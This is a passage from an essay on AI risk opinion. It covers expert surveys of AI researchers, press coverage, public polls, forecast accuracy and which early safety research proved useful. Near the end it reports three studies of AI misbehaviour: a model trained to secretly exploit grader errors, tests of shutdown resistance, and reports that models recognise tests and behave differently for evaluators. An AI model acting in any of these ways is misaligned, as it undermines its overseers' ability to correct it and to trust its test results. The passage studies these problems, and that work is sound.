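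Stuart Russell had ticked that box himself, and he and Allan Dafoe complained in MIT Technology Review that Etzioni had completely misconstrued his answer. They wrote that, by Etzioni's logic, people should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change. Bostrom did not expect superintelligence soon either, and had written that the respondents in his own polls gave too little probability to late dates.

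Etzioni's results were consistent with the polls he was criticising. The median respondent among the most-cited authors gave a 50 per cent chance of human-level machines by 2050, and then a 50 per cent chance of superintelligence within another 30 years. Anyone who held those views in 2016 would have answered "more than 25 years" to Etzioni's question.

Müller and Bostrom had at least asked about harm. Dafoe and Russell pointed out that more than half of the most-cited authors who replied gave at least a 15 per cent chance to a bad or extremely bad outcome. They were right to cite this question, although with 29 replies "more than half" may have meant only 15 people. Dafoe and Russell also remarked that Etzioni could just as well have announced that 75 per cent of experts thought superintelligence inevitable. That headline would also have been wrong, since people can expect something without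 thinking it inevitable.

Etzioni's poll was still good evidence against anyone who claimed that superintelligence was close. Very few of these senior researchers expected it within 25 years, and a quarter thought it would never arrive. In a response that November, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and he agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He continued to present his poll as data about the risk of AI, without explaining how predicted dates alone could measure that risk.

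Pollsters on the other side of the argument can make similar mistakes. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts what percentage of the panel would say in 2030 that AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) pointed out that the institute then reported the answers as the probability of each kind of progress. An expert who felt certain that progress would be moderate, but expected a quarter of the panel to call it rapid, would have answered 25 per cent for "rapid". The institute corrected its wording.

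### How the wording changed the dates

Both early polls included few of the people who were then making deep learning work. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey conducted in May and June 2016. The team, which was led by Katja Grace of AI Impacts and included Dafoe, invited all 1,634 researchers with papers at the 2015 NIPS and ICML conferences and received 352 replies, a response rate of 21 per cent. The paper was the 16th most discussed in the world in 2017, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods.

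The team set a higher standard than Müller and Bostrom had, requiring machines to do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It asked some respondents when machines would meet this standard, and others when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. Because occupations are made up of tasks, consistent forecasts would put the date for occupations no later than the date for tasks.

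The researchers also asked for the dates in two ways. Half of the respondents said how many years it would take to reach a given probability, and the other half gave the probability for a given number of years. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) lists the median answers:

| What machines can do | Years until an even chance | Chance within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Every task | 40 | 10% |
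| The job of an AI researcher | 50 | 1% |
| Every occupation | 90 | 0.01% |

Taken literally, the survey answers implied that machines would be better than people at every task ten years before they could replace an AI researcher, and 50 years before they could do every job. The answers also depended on whether the question asked for a date or a probability. People asked when machines would have an even chance of doing every task said 40 years, but people asked for the chance within 40 years said only 30 per cent.

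After combining both forms of the question, Grace and colleagues published a forecast of 45 years for tasks and 122 years for occupations. A reader could therefore cite the same survey to say that experts expected human-level AI around 2061 or around 2138. Nobody knows why the answers differed so much. Respondents asked about occupations had first thought about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and about which job would be among the last to be automated. This may have reminded them of difficulties that respondents asked about tasks did not consider.

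Forecasts also varied widely with where researchers had studied. Those with first degrees from Asia expected machines to surpass people at every task in 30 years, while those with first degrees from North America expected it to take 74. Yet when asked how much they thought they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the date, more than half of the respondents answered "not much".

### Bad outcomes and the priority of safety

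Grace and colleagues asked about danger directly. The median respondent gave a 20 per cent chance that machines better than people at everything would be extremely good for humanity in the long run, 25 per cent that they would be good on balance, 10 per cent that they would be bad, and 5 per cent that they would be extremely bad, with human extinction as the example. Grace thought that any group of scientists who said this about their own project deserved special notice, but she allowed that the respondents might be misusing small probabilities.

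Forty-eight per cent of respondents wanted society to give more priority to AI safety research, and 12 per cent wanted less. The survey defined this research broadly, to include making algorithms easier to understand and working out policies to spread the benefits of AI, so a respondent could want more of it without worrying about superintelligence.

A better test was to show respondents a summary of Russell's own argument that an advanced machine might give people "exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Seventy per cent considered this at least a moderately important problem. But 63 per cent thought working on it now was less valuable than working on other problems in AI, and only about 8 per cent thought it more valuable. Half of the respondents thought the argument for an intelligence explosion was unlikely to be right.

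Most respondents accepted an important premise of AI safety arguments, that a capable machine with a badly chosen goal would be a real problem. But most disagreed with Russell's conclusion that researchers should work on it without delay. AI Impacts therefore overstated the result when it summed up these answers as broad support for "the premises and conclusions of AI safety arguments". The answers supported Etzioni's position better than his own poll did.

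### What respondents thought worried people had misunderstood

The survey also asked how far people's concerns about AI came from misunderstanding AI research. Of 118 people who answered, most thought misunderstanding played a large part, and 74 described the mistakes. A member of AI Impacts sorted their comments into categories, placing some in more than one. Thirteen respondents thought worried people underestimated how long general AI would take at the present rate. Ten mentioned other exaggerated ideas of what AI could already do, and nine thought people didn't realize how far it was from handling open-ended tasks. Eleven objected to the idea that AI would control people or fight them, and seven blamed fiction. Only two complained that people thought powerful AI was further away than it was.

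Grace (2017) suspected that the first three groups of comments expressed the same view. In this view, the impressive programs of the time could do a few carefully specified things but often failed at slight variations, so building a machine that could manage even the life of a rat seemed wildly ambitious. She deferred to the researchers on this and tentatively concluded that general AI was probably further away than she had thought.

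But Grace also wondered whether they had identified the real disagreement. In her experience, AI researchers often assumed that nobody should worry about something decades before it was likely to happen, so they supposed that anyone who was worried expected dangerous AI soon. Etzioni's headline relied on the same assumption. The question was also very broad, since "people's concerns" covered both Russell's argument and newspaper stories about killer robots, and respondents may have been thinking mainly of the stories.

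### What changed after 2016

In 2019 another team, which included Dafoe, surveyed authors from the same two conferences. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports that 524 people responded, a fifth of those invited. They were asked when machines would together be able to do almost all economically relevant tasks. This was an easier standard than the earlier survey's, but the median date was still about 2060. Respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 2 per cent.

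AI Impacts repeated its survey in the summer of 2022 and again in October 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. The 2023 survey added authors from four more conferences and journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) compares the results with those of 2016.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |
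| Even chance of machines better at every task | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Extremely good outcome (median) | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Extremely bad outcome (median) | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Want more priority for safety research | 48% | 68% | 70% |

In little more than a year, the expected date moved 13 years earlier. The median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome didn't change, and the share of respondents who put it at 10 per cent or more fell from 48 to 38 per cent. The new venues don't explain the change in dates, because respondents from the original two conferences held very similar views to the rest. So researchers could come to expect such machines sooner without becoming more afraid of them, which is another reason not to infer their views about danger from the dates they predicted.

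The clearest change since 2016 is the growth in support for safety research. This growth is larger than it looks, because respondents compared the priority the research should have with the priority it had at the time, and society was already spending much more on it in 2023. The share of researchers who called Russell's problem very important or among the most important in the field also rose, from 39 per cent in 2016 to 54 per cent in 2023. Even then, researchers didn't generally think the problem more valuable to work on immediately than others, and 55 per cent still believed that people's concerns about AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding.

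The effects of wording persisted too. In all three surveys, the date for every occupation was more than 60 years later than the date for every task. In 2023 the team also asked different groups different questions about extinction. Among those asked about extinction or permanent disempowerment from any future advance in AI, 47 per cent gave it at least a 10 per cent chance. Among those asked specifically about people's inability to control advanced AI causing such an outcome, 51 per cent did. The second event is narrower, so it can't be more likely than the first. The difference is small enough to be due to chance, but respondents didn't give the narrower event a lower probability, as they should have.

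In 2023, AI Impacts asked researchers which pace of AI progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future; 35 per cent chose a slower pace and 39 per cent a faster one. Opinion may have shifted again since then. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. The questions differed, so the figures can't show exactly how much opinion has changed.

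### Who did not answer

About four-fifths of the people invited in 2016 did not reply, and the proportion was higher in the later surveys. If worried researchers were more likely to answer, the results would exaggerate how worried the profession was. Grace and her colleagues tried to prevent this by giving no hint of the questions in the invitation. The opening page, reproduced in AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout*, described only a study of "progress in artificial intelligence". They also paid people to take part.

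In 2016 Grace and colleagues compared the respondents to their survey with a random sample of the researchers who did not respond. The respondents had on average 2,740 citations and 8.6 years in the field, and the non-respondents had 4,528 citations and 11.1 years. Grace and colleagues called these differences small, although the non-respondents had about 65 percent more citations. Neither citations nor experience predicted when a respondent expected human-level machines, so the imbalance probably had little effect on the survey's forecasts.

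The 2023 survey provides more direct evidence about who chose to respond. Only about one respondent in ten had thought extensively about the social effects of machines more intelligent than people, so the survey had not mainly attracted enthusiasts for the subject. Ninety-five per cent of those who began the survey finished it, so few left because they disliked the questions. In 2022, more than a quarter stopped before the end. People who replied may still have differed in opinion from those who didn't, but a very large difference is less likely than in Müller and Bostrom's polls.

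### Whether builders of AI are experts on its dangers

Even a perfect survey would show only what AI researchers believe. They know which methods work and which problems are hard, but the danger from AI also depends on what goals future machines will have and how governments and companies will behave. Researchers have not always judged their own subject well. When Müller and Bostrom asked in 2012 and 2013 which approaches might contribute most to human-level machines, more respondents chose cognitive science (48 per cent) than neural networks (40 per cent).

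Superforecasters, who have excellent records at predicting nearer events, are an alternative to AI researchers as a source of estimates. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 comparison in which Karger and colleagues asked several groups how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 0.38 per cent among superforecasters, 3 per cent among AI experts and 4.75 per cent among specialists in existential risk. No group had a record of predicting anything like extinction. Karger and colleagues also found that college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was asked. Graduates who had first seen the odds of other rare events gave much lower answers. The 5 per cent that AI researchers gave year after year may partly reflect a habit of choosing a small round number.

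*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) examined whether researchers were sceptical because they didn't know the arguments. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published machine learning papers, and about a tenth replied. Most of the safety researchers among his 111 respondents came from the Cambridge fellowship that funded his work. The respondents' answers fell into two clusters. Some saw future AI as a tool that people could always switch off, and others saw it as an agent that would develop drives of its own.

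Seventy-seven per cent of Field's respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43 per cent thought that people generally overstated those risks. Sixty-three per cent knew at most the name of instrumental convergence, the idea behind Russell's coffee robot. Respondents who knew the idea better were less likely to call the risks overstated.

Field suggests that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with safety research more than from disagreement with it. His evidence for this is weak. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in people's answers. It could also arise because people who are already worried read about the subject. Half of the respondents expected advanced AI to develop a drive for self-preservation, so some of them accepted much of the idea without knowing its name. Field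 also had respondents read a short passage, such as Russell's explanation of the danger or an ordinary news article about AI, but none of the passages clearly changed their minds. A few minutes' reading is a mild test, but the result does not support the hope that explaining the argument would persuade sceptics.

Field quotes Roman Yampolskiy's comparison with computer security, where a good programmer is not necessarily a security expert. The comparison is a fair warning against relying on the opinions of people who build AI. But a security expert can prove a programmer wrong by breaking into the program, and nobody in the 2010s could do the equivalent with a superintelligence. Safety researchers had thought about the danger longer than most of their colleagues, but many had chosen the work because they already believed the danger was real.

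## What the press and the public made of AI risk

Many AI researchers thought journalists had frightened the public. They remembered the headlines about demons and killer robots, but most newspaper coverage of AI was favourable, and much of it began with a company's announcement. A large minority of the public worried about human extinction when pollsters asked about it, but very few people put AI near the top of a list of dangers.

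### Thirty years of the *New York Times*

*Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016) provides the longest record of the coverage. Eric Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, had co-chaired the 2009 panel that doubted there would be an intelligence explosion. He and Ethan Fast collected more than three million *New York Times* articles published between 1986 and 2016, and picked out over 8,000 paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". Three paid online workers read each paragraph, rated how optimistic it was about AI, and marked which hopes and concerns from a list it expressed.

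Coverage of AI fell to its lowest level in 1995 and rose steeply from late 2009, several years before Hawking and Musk warned about AI. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the whole period. But the share of AI articles that mentioned losing control of AI more than tripled between the 1980s and the 2010s.

That last result relies on only 231 mentions of losing control in 30 years, fewer than eight a year, so a few articles could change a year's percentage a lot. Fast and Horvitz also accepted a label if just one of the three workers had chosen it. When they checked this rule on paragraphs about military uses of AI, about a fifth of the labels were wrong. Requiring two votes removed the errors but missed 41 per cent of the correct labels. They also trained a program to recognise the same fear in posts on Reddit, a large discussion site, and found a similar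 rise between 2010 and 2015, which makes it less likely that the trend was limited to one newspaper.

Articles about AI drew on science fiction throughout the 30 years, and references to fiction became more common, although the newspaper's keyword "science fiction" was most closely associated with AI in the early 1990s. From 2010 to 2015, the distinctive keywords included "doomsday", "driverless vehicles" and "e-learning". Fast and Horvitz used films to define loss of control, giving as examples *Ex Machina* and Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* series.

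### Whose voices the press used

In 2018 the Oxford researchers Brennen and Nielsen examined eight months of reporting on AI by six British news outlets. *An Industry-Led Debate* concluded that the outlets often repeated companies' claims about the value of AI and treated it mainly as a private commercial matter. Nearly 60 per cent of the articles were about a company's product, initiative or announcement. A third of the sources came from industry, more than from any other group, and 12 per cent of the articles mentioned Elon Musk, according to the Oxford Martin School's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018). Some of those articles may not have been about his warnings about AI, since he also ran companies that journalists frequently covered.

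Among the problems with AI, right-leaning outlets emphasised economics and competition between countries, while left-leaning ones emphasised ethics and discrimination. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* reports that several other studies also found that coverage was led by industry and generally positive.

Researchers who complained of alarmism were right that frightening stories had become more common, but these stories did not dominate the news. People who studied bias had at least as much reason to complain about the coverage, because reporters covering a product launch are unlikely to ask whom the product harms.

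### What people told pollsters

Companies, think tanks and governments have done much of the polling on AI, as Zhang notes in a review, and their questions differ a great deal. In December 2014, just after Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race, YouGov asked Americans whether they agreed. Twenty-seven per cent said it probably would and 50 per cent said it probably would not. YouGov's headline was about the "four out of ten under-30s" who expected AI to end humanity, a figure rounded up from 38 per cent in the most frightened age group.

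Four months later, the Monmouth University Poll telephoned 1,005 American adults and asked how worried they were that intelligent machines "could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race". Sixteen per cent were very worried and 28 per cent somewhat worried. People can worry about a threat without thinking it probable, which may explain why the total, 44 per cent, is so much higher than YouGov's 27 per cent.

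In early 2016, 36 per cent of people in Britain told YouGov that AI threatened humanity's long-term survival, according to Business Insider's *Over a third of people think AI poses a threat to humanity* (2016). The robotics news site Robohub reported that 60 per cent of them expected robots and AI to reduce the number of jobs within ten years.

One of the most detailed polls of the decade came from FHI's Center for the Governance of AI. *Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2019) reports the answers of 2,000 American adults whom YouGov surveyed online in June 2018. After reading a short definition of AI with five examples of its uses, such as translation or diagnosing disease, 41 per cent supported developing it, 22 per cent were opposed, and the rest were neutral or unsure.

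Support was weaker for "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median person. Thirty-one per cent supported developing it and 27 per cent opposed it. When Zhang and Dafoe asked about its long-run effect on humanity, 26 per cent expected it to be good and 34 per cent expected it to be bad, including 12 per cent who chose "extremely bad", an option that included possible human extinction.

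AI researchers answered a similar question in 2016, but they divided 100 per cent among the possible outcomes, whereas the public had to pick one. The researchers seemed more hopeful, giving on average a 27 per cent chance of an extremely good outcome and 9 per cent of an extremely bad one. But a member of the public who saw a 9 per cent chance of extinction might well have picked "on balance good", so the public's 12 per cent and the researchers' 9 per cent measure different things.

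The two groups disagreed more clearly about dates. The median member of the public gave a 54 per cent chance that such machines would exist by 2028, while the researchers had given a 50 per cent chance by 2061. The researchers' question set a stricter standard, but Zhang and Dafoe doubted that this explained such a large gap. In a 2017 pilot survey, they had asked Americans about AI with the abilities of an average person and got similarly early dates.

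Kate Crawford may have been right that affluent white men were the loudest public voices on superintelligence, but worry about AI was not confined to the affluent or the educated. In Monmouth's 2015 poll, 54 per cent of people with no education beyond high school worried that AI could threaten humanity's existence, compared with 28 per cent of college graduates. High earners and men were also more likely to support developing high-level machine intelligence. Forty-seven per cent of people with household incomes above $100,000 supported it, compared with 24 per cent of those below $30,000, as did 39 per cent of men and 25 per cent of women.

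### How AI ranked among other dangers

Zhang and Dafoe also asked respondents to rate the likelihood and impact of global risks over the next ten years. Each person rated five of 15 risks from a World Economic Forum list. Respondents rated harm from AI among the less likely and less serious risks, along with harm from synthetic biology. They thought natural disasters, cyberattacks and extreme weather were the most likely, as did nearly 1,000 experts the Forum had surveyed.

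The order of the estimates, from most to least likely, is more useful than the percentages, because the averages, taken literally, implied that about eight of the 15 disasters would strike within a decade, each doing significant harm to at least a tenth of the world's population. The ten-year limit may also have hidden some concern about AI, since a person could expect powerful machines by 2028 but harm from them only later.

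Respondents then judged 13 problems that AI might cause. They thought surveillance, fake content online, cyberattacks and threats to data privacy were the most likely to affect large numbers of people. Bias in hiring and machines that act against their users' values ranked in the middle. Bias in criminal justice and a failure of critical AI systems that kills at least a tenth of humanity ranked near the bottom. Respondents considered all 13 problems important, but they did not rate the ones that AI safety and AI ethics researchers were competing to promote as the most likely.

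### Awareness, agreement and priority

These polls measure three things that people often confuse: whether someone is aware of a risk, whether they agree that it is real when an interviewer raises it, and whether they give it enough priority to act on it or put it ahead of other problems.

Many respondents to the Monmouth University Poll (2023) evidently agreed with a warning about AI that they had hardly come across before. Interviewers telephoned 805 Americans that January. Ninety-one per cent had heard of artificial intelligence, and 55 per cent were worried that it might threaten humanity's existence. People who had heard a lot about recent developments were about as worried as people who had heard little or nothing.

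Fifty-five per cent also favoured a federal agency to regulate AI, much as another agency approves drugs. The results by age suggest that these were not the same people who feared for humanity. Adults under 35 were the least worried about human existence (46 per cent) and the most in favour of an agency (76 per cent). Sixty-one per cent of people aged 55 and over were worried, but fewer than half of all those aged 35 and over wanted an agency. Young people may have wanted one for other reasons, such as facial recognition or the effect of AI on jobs.

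Even support for an agency is weak evidence that people see AI risk as a priority, because they can say yes to a pollster without giving anything up. YouGov's British polls on human extinction provide a better test, since respondents have to choose between dangers. In YouGov (2022), a survey of 1,747 adults, respondents could name up to three likely causes of extinction, and they also said which dangers the government should plan for. Only 7 per cent named robots or AI as a likely cause, but 43 per cent wanted the government to plan for threats from them. Even more, 72 per cent, wanted a plan for the death of the bees, although only 16 per cent thought it a likely cause.

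Survey results in the 2010s already depended heavily on the question asked. In 2016, 36 per cent of the British public agreed that AI threatened humanity's survival, but only 5 per cent named it among the three most likely causes of extinction. Campaigners and sceptics could therefore each cite an accurate figure to support their view of public opinion.

### Whether the warnings changed opinion

Finding out whether the warnings of 2014 to 2017 changed people's minds requires polls that asked the same question before and after them. Comparable opinion data on AI are rare, according to Our World in Data, which compiles long-run statistics. The table shows the main questions that pollsters repeated.

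| Question | Where | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Would AI do more harm than good? | United States | 39% (1987), 42% (2015), 41% (2023) |
| Are you worried that AI could threaten humanity's existence? | United States | 44% (2015), 55% (2023) |
| Is AI among the three likeliest causes of extinction? | Britain | 5% (2016), 7% (2022), 17% (2023) |
| Should the government plan for threats from AI? | Britain | 27% (2016), 43% (2022), 64% (2023) |
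| Do you have a positive view of robots? | European Union | 70% (2012), 64% (2014) |

None of the questions about extinction was asked before 2014, so nobody can measure the immediate effect of Hawking's and Musk's warnings. The share of Americans who expected more harm than good was almost the same in 2015 as in 1987, when hardly anyone was warning about superintelligence. The share who expected more good than harm fell from 20 to 11 per cent, but the drop could have happened at any time in those 28 years.

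The British figures suggest that the later warnings did little to raise the priority people gave to AI risk. Between 2016 and 2022, a period that included Musk's quarrel with Zuckerberg and the release of *Slaughterbots*, the share naming AI as a likely cause of extinction rose by only two percentage points. Support for government planning rose by 16 points, the best sign of a gradual change. Some of that rise may reflect greater support for planning in general after the pandemic, although support for planning against nuclear war rose by only three points.

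European attitudes to robots clearly worsened in these years, but probably for reasons other than AI risk. Gnambs and Appel, in *Are robots becoming unpopular?*, analysed interviews with 80,396 people in 27 countries, conducted in 2012, 2014 and 2017 for the Eurobarometer, the European Union's regular opinion survey. Interviewers described a robot as a machine that helps people with everyday or dangerous tasks. On a scale from 0 to 9, average comfort with a robot assisting at work was 5.1 in 2012, 5.0 in 2014 and 4.2 in 2017. Comfort with having surgery performed by a robot rose slightly, from 2.9 to 3.2. A general fear of machines taking over would probably have affected both. According to the University of Würzburg, the researchers suggested that people had been hearing more about job losses.

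The larger changes came after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Monmouth found that worry about existential risk from AI rose by 11 points between 2015 and January 2023, more than its margins of error can explain. This rise came before that year's letters about a pause and extinction. By June 2023, shortly after researchers and executives signed the extinction statement, the proportion of Britons naming AI as a likely cause of human extinction had reached 17 per cent, still far below the 55 per cent who named nuclear war (YouGov, 2023). The warnings of the 2010s had won the attention of important donors and researchers, but there is little evidence that they changed the wider public's views.

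### The polls of 2025 and 2026

Americans' fear that AI will cause human extinction has not risen steadily since then. When YouGov asked 20,810 adults in 2023 how concerned they were that AI would end the human race, 46 per cent were very or somewhat concerned. MarketingProfs reported that the share was 36 per cent in late 2024, and YouGov (2025) put it at 43 per cent in June 2025. But in YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a poll taken that August, only 16 per cent of Americans named AI among the three most likely causes of extinction, while 55 per cent named nuclear war.

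Poll answers still depend greatly on wording. In an October 2025 YouGov poll reported by Android Central, most Americans said it was at least somewhat likely that AI would one day destroy humanity, and 61 per cent thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. The two beliefs are compatible, since a machine might be dangerous without being cleverer than people, but it seems more likely that many respondents were agreeing with whatever sounded plausible.

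Pessimism about AI's effect on ordinary life has grown. The Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found in March that 55 per cent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up from 44 per cent eleven months earlier. Among Americans under 30, the share who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 31 per cent in 2021 to 55 per cent in 2026, according to Pew Research Center figures reported by TechRadar (2026). In Britain, seven in ten people were worried about AI's economic effects, and one in five thought it would cause civil unrest, according to King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026).

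## Whether the work began too early

Many of the decade's disagreements were about timing. Sceptics such as Andrew Ng thought nobody could do useful work on controlling advanced AI until something like it existed. MIRI and its critics in machine learning both thought the research might take decades, and that waiting was therefore the greater risk. Most AI researchers surveyed in 2016 leaned towards the sceptics and considered other problems in AI more valuable to work on at the time than the one Russell described. But when Grace and colleagues asked how difficult it was, 33 per cent called it harder than other problems in the field and 26 per cent called it easier.

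Robin Hanson, the economist on whose blog Yudkowsky first published his essays, argued for waiting in a 2019 interview with AI Impacts. He considered a case in which the best guess is that human-level AI will take 200 years. If it depends on one sudden discovery, it has about a one in 200 chance of arriving in any given year, including the next, and Hanson thought that was high enough to justify some work immediately. If it depends on thousands of small improvements, it will take 200 years, give or take 20, and people can leave the problem to their descendants. Hanson thought innovation consisted mostly of small improvements, in AI as elsewhere.

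AI has since improved fairly steadily, as he expected. But his argument works only for someone who knows roughly how long the process will take. Small improvements can add up over 20 years or over 200, and in the 2010s nobody could tell which it would be.

Adam Gleave, a safety researcher who also spoke to AI Impacts, described a more practical reason for waiting. As advanced AI got closer, hundreds of times more people would be working on the problem anyway, so one person's early efforts might add very little. Gleave still saw value in early work that these later researchers could use.

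### Forecasts and events

In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the strongest Go programs, guessed that a computer would beat a top professional without a handicap in "maybe ten years". AlphaGo did so two years later. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* reports that by May 2017 it had also beaten Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world. In 2011 another Go programmer, Hiroshi Yamashita, had extrapolated the trend in computer Go and predicted a date only one year too early. Progress then slowed for a while, so anyone repeating the calculation in 2015 would probably have predicted a less accurate date.

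The 2016 survey of AI researchers covered 32 specific tasks, which allows a wider comparison. For each of five tasks, the table shows the year by which respondents collectively gave AI an even chance of managing it. Levermore (2023) judged which tasks AI had done by February 2023.

| Task | Even chance by | Had AI done it? |
|---|---|---|
| Play Angry Birds better than the best people | 2019 | Not by February 2023 |
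| Win the World Series of Poker | 2020 | Yes, by February 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2022 | Not by February 2023 |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 2025 | Disputed |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2050 | All 12 problems solved in December 2025 |

The largest error was about the Putnam, a very hard contest for undergraduates in the United States and Canada. In 2016 the median respondent gave AI only a 10 per cent chance of winning it by 2031. The company Axiom Math received the 2025 problems from an official supervisor as each half of the exam began. Its program proved all 12, eight of them within the time allowed to students, according to Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026). Eight solutions might not have beaten the best student, but two other systems have also solved all 12, according to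 *LEAP* (2026).

The experiments in *LEAP* also suggest why people can miss such changes. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved none of the problems when it had to write each computer-checkable proof in one go, even with 128 attempts at each. Systems that could test a partial proof and try again did far better.

Researchers in 2016 had put some tasks in the wrong order. They expected robots to fold laundry almost 30 years before a program could match the best mathematics students. According to *Atari early*, they were also too optimistic about Angry Birds, and the organisers of a contest for programs that play it cited the survey as a reason to try harder. That article counted the Atari task as done well before the forecast date, while Levermore counted it as not done, so checking a forecast takes some judgement.

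Over all 32 tasks, Levermore found that AI had managed ten, against about nine that the researchers had expected by then, and concluded that they had forecast fairly well. The score they received is less impressive. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability someone gave and what happened, counting 1 for an event that occurred and 0 for one that didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who answers 50 per cent every time scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21. A person who knew only that ten of the 32 things would happen, and gave each the same probability, would have scored:

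*(10/32) × (22/32) ≈ 0.21*

This comparison is a little harsh, because nobody could have known that total in 2016 and the scoring method rounded many of the researchers' probabilities down. Shuffling their forecasts among the tasks at random gave a worse score of 0.31, which suggests that they had some idea of what would come first. Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, joked that nobody had predicted the AI revolution except the 352 experts whom Grace asked. The experts foresaw its general pace better than Ng or Brooks, who had spoken of centuries. But safety research planned around their forecast for mathematics would have come about 25 years late.

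Forecasts still differ by decades. In April and May 2026 a panel of experts forecast when AI would outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. Assuming this happened, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065, and the superforecasters' median was 2047. Including the 20 per cent chance that it doesn't happen this century, the experts' forecast reaches 50 per cent between 2050 and 2065.

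The same experts were too cautious about the near future. They expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would be able to complete software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours, with an 80% success rate. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported that Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023 2026* tracks the predictions of a number of other forecasters. Nearly all of those who changed their dates in 2025 moved them later, but everyone who changed a date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier.

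If the median expert is right, someone who started work on AI safety in 2010 began about 40 years before human-level AI. Whether that was too early depends on how much anyone could learn so far ahead.

### What people still use

Learning from human feedback is the clearest counterexample to the claim that early research was useless. Companies use it to train chatbots that did not exist when Christiano and his colleagues tested their version in 2017. It is less clearly a success for safety, because it also made AI more useful.

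Interpretability research also began on weaker systems. In the later 2010s Chris Olah and others studied networks that recognise images, and found units that responded to curves or to dogs' heads. Researchers have since extended this work to language models. In 2025 Anthropic staff trained a model to pursue the hidden goal of exploiting errors in the system that graded its answers, and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that could examine the model's internal workings and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only question the model, failed. Searching the training data also helped, so the result doesn't show how much interpretability contributed. A goal that researchers have planted may also be easier to find than one that nobody intended.

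Safety researchers disagree about how much interpretability will achieve. McLean (2024) interviewed 17 of them for *Big Picture AI Safety* between March 2023 and February 2024, and interpretability was among the work they were most excited about. Evan Hubinger thought it was the only way to rule out deception by an AI. Ajeya Cotra thought that testing a model's behaviour from outside might supply up to 85 per cent of what people needed, and that getting the rest from interpretability would require breakthroughs that might not come in time.

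Tests for resistance to shutdown also draw heavily on work from the 2010s. Omohundro, Bostrom and MIRI's researchers had explained why a system might resist being shut down, and in 2025 Palisade Research tested whether AI models did. Its experiment needed none of the mathematics in MIRI's paper on corrigibility. The theorists had contributed a useful question, even though they had no answer to it. They also left out some practical difficulties. One of McLean's interviewees pointed out that engineers build data centres to keep running through power cuts, which makes it harder to design a quick way of switching off an AI inside one.

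Another early idea, Bostrom's system that behaves well because it knows people are watching, has become a problem for testers. Paul Christiano told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that AI systems can now recognise a test and already adjust their behaviour to suit the evaluator (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). A model can do this without any long-term plan, but the behaviour still makes good test results harder to trust.

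Agent foundations has had much less visible use. Two of McLean's interviewees criticised MIRI for relying on idealised agents such as AIXI, and Adrià Garriga-Alonso expected current projects based only on theory to do no better than past ones. McLean asked people from MIRI for interviews, but none was available. Hubinger defended the early theory, saying that researchers then had no capable, general-purpose models to experiment on, but by the time of his interview he thought the best work was all empirical.

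That is a fair defence of the people who did the work, but it also supports part of the sceptics' argument. If theory was the best anyone could do before the systems existed, and little of it helped once they did, then this part of the work did begin too early. Researchers were experimenting on Atari games in 2017, so theory wasn't the only choice for the whole decade, although it was a more natural one in 2010, before deep learning had taken over.

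### Assumptions that failed

Many early arguments, especially MIRI's, assumed that programmers would write an AI's goal by hand. The danger was that they would leave something out. Developers now instead train a network to predict enormous amounts of text, then adjust its behaviour with further training, and nobody can reliably tell what goals it has acquired, if any.

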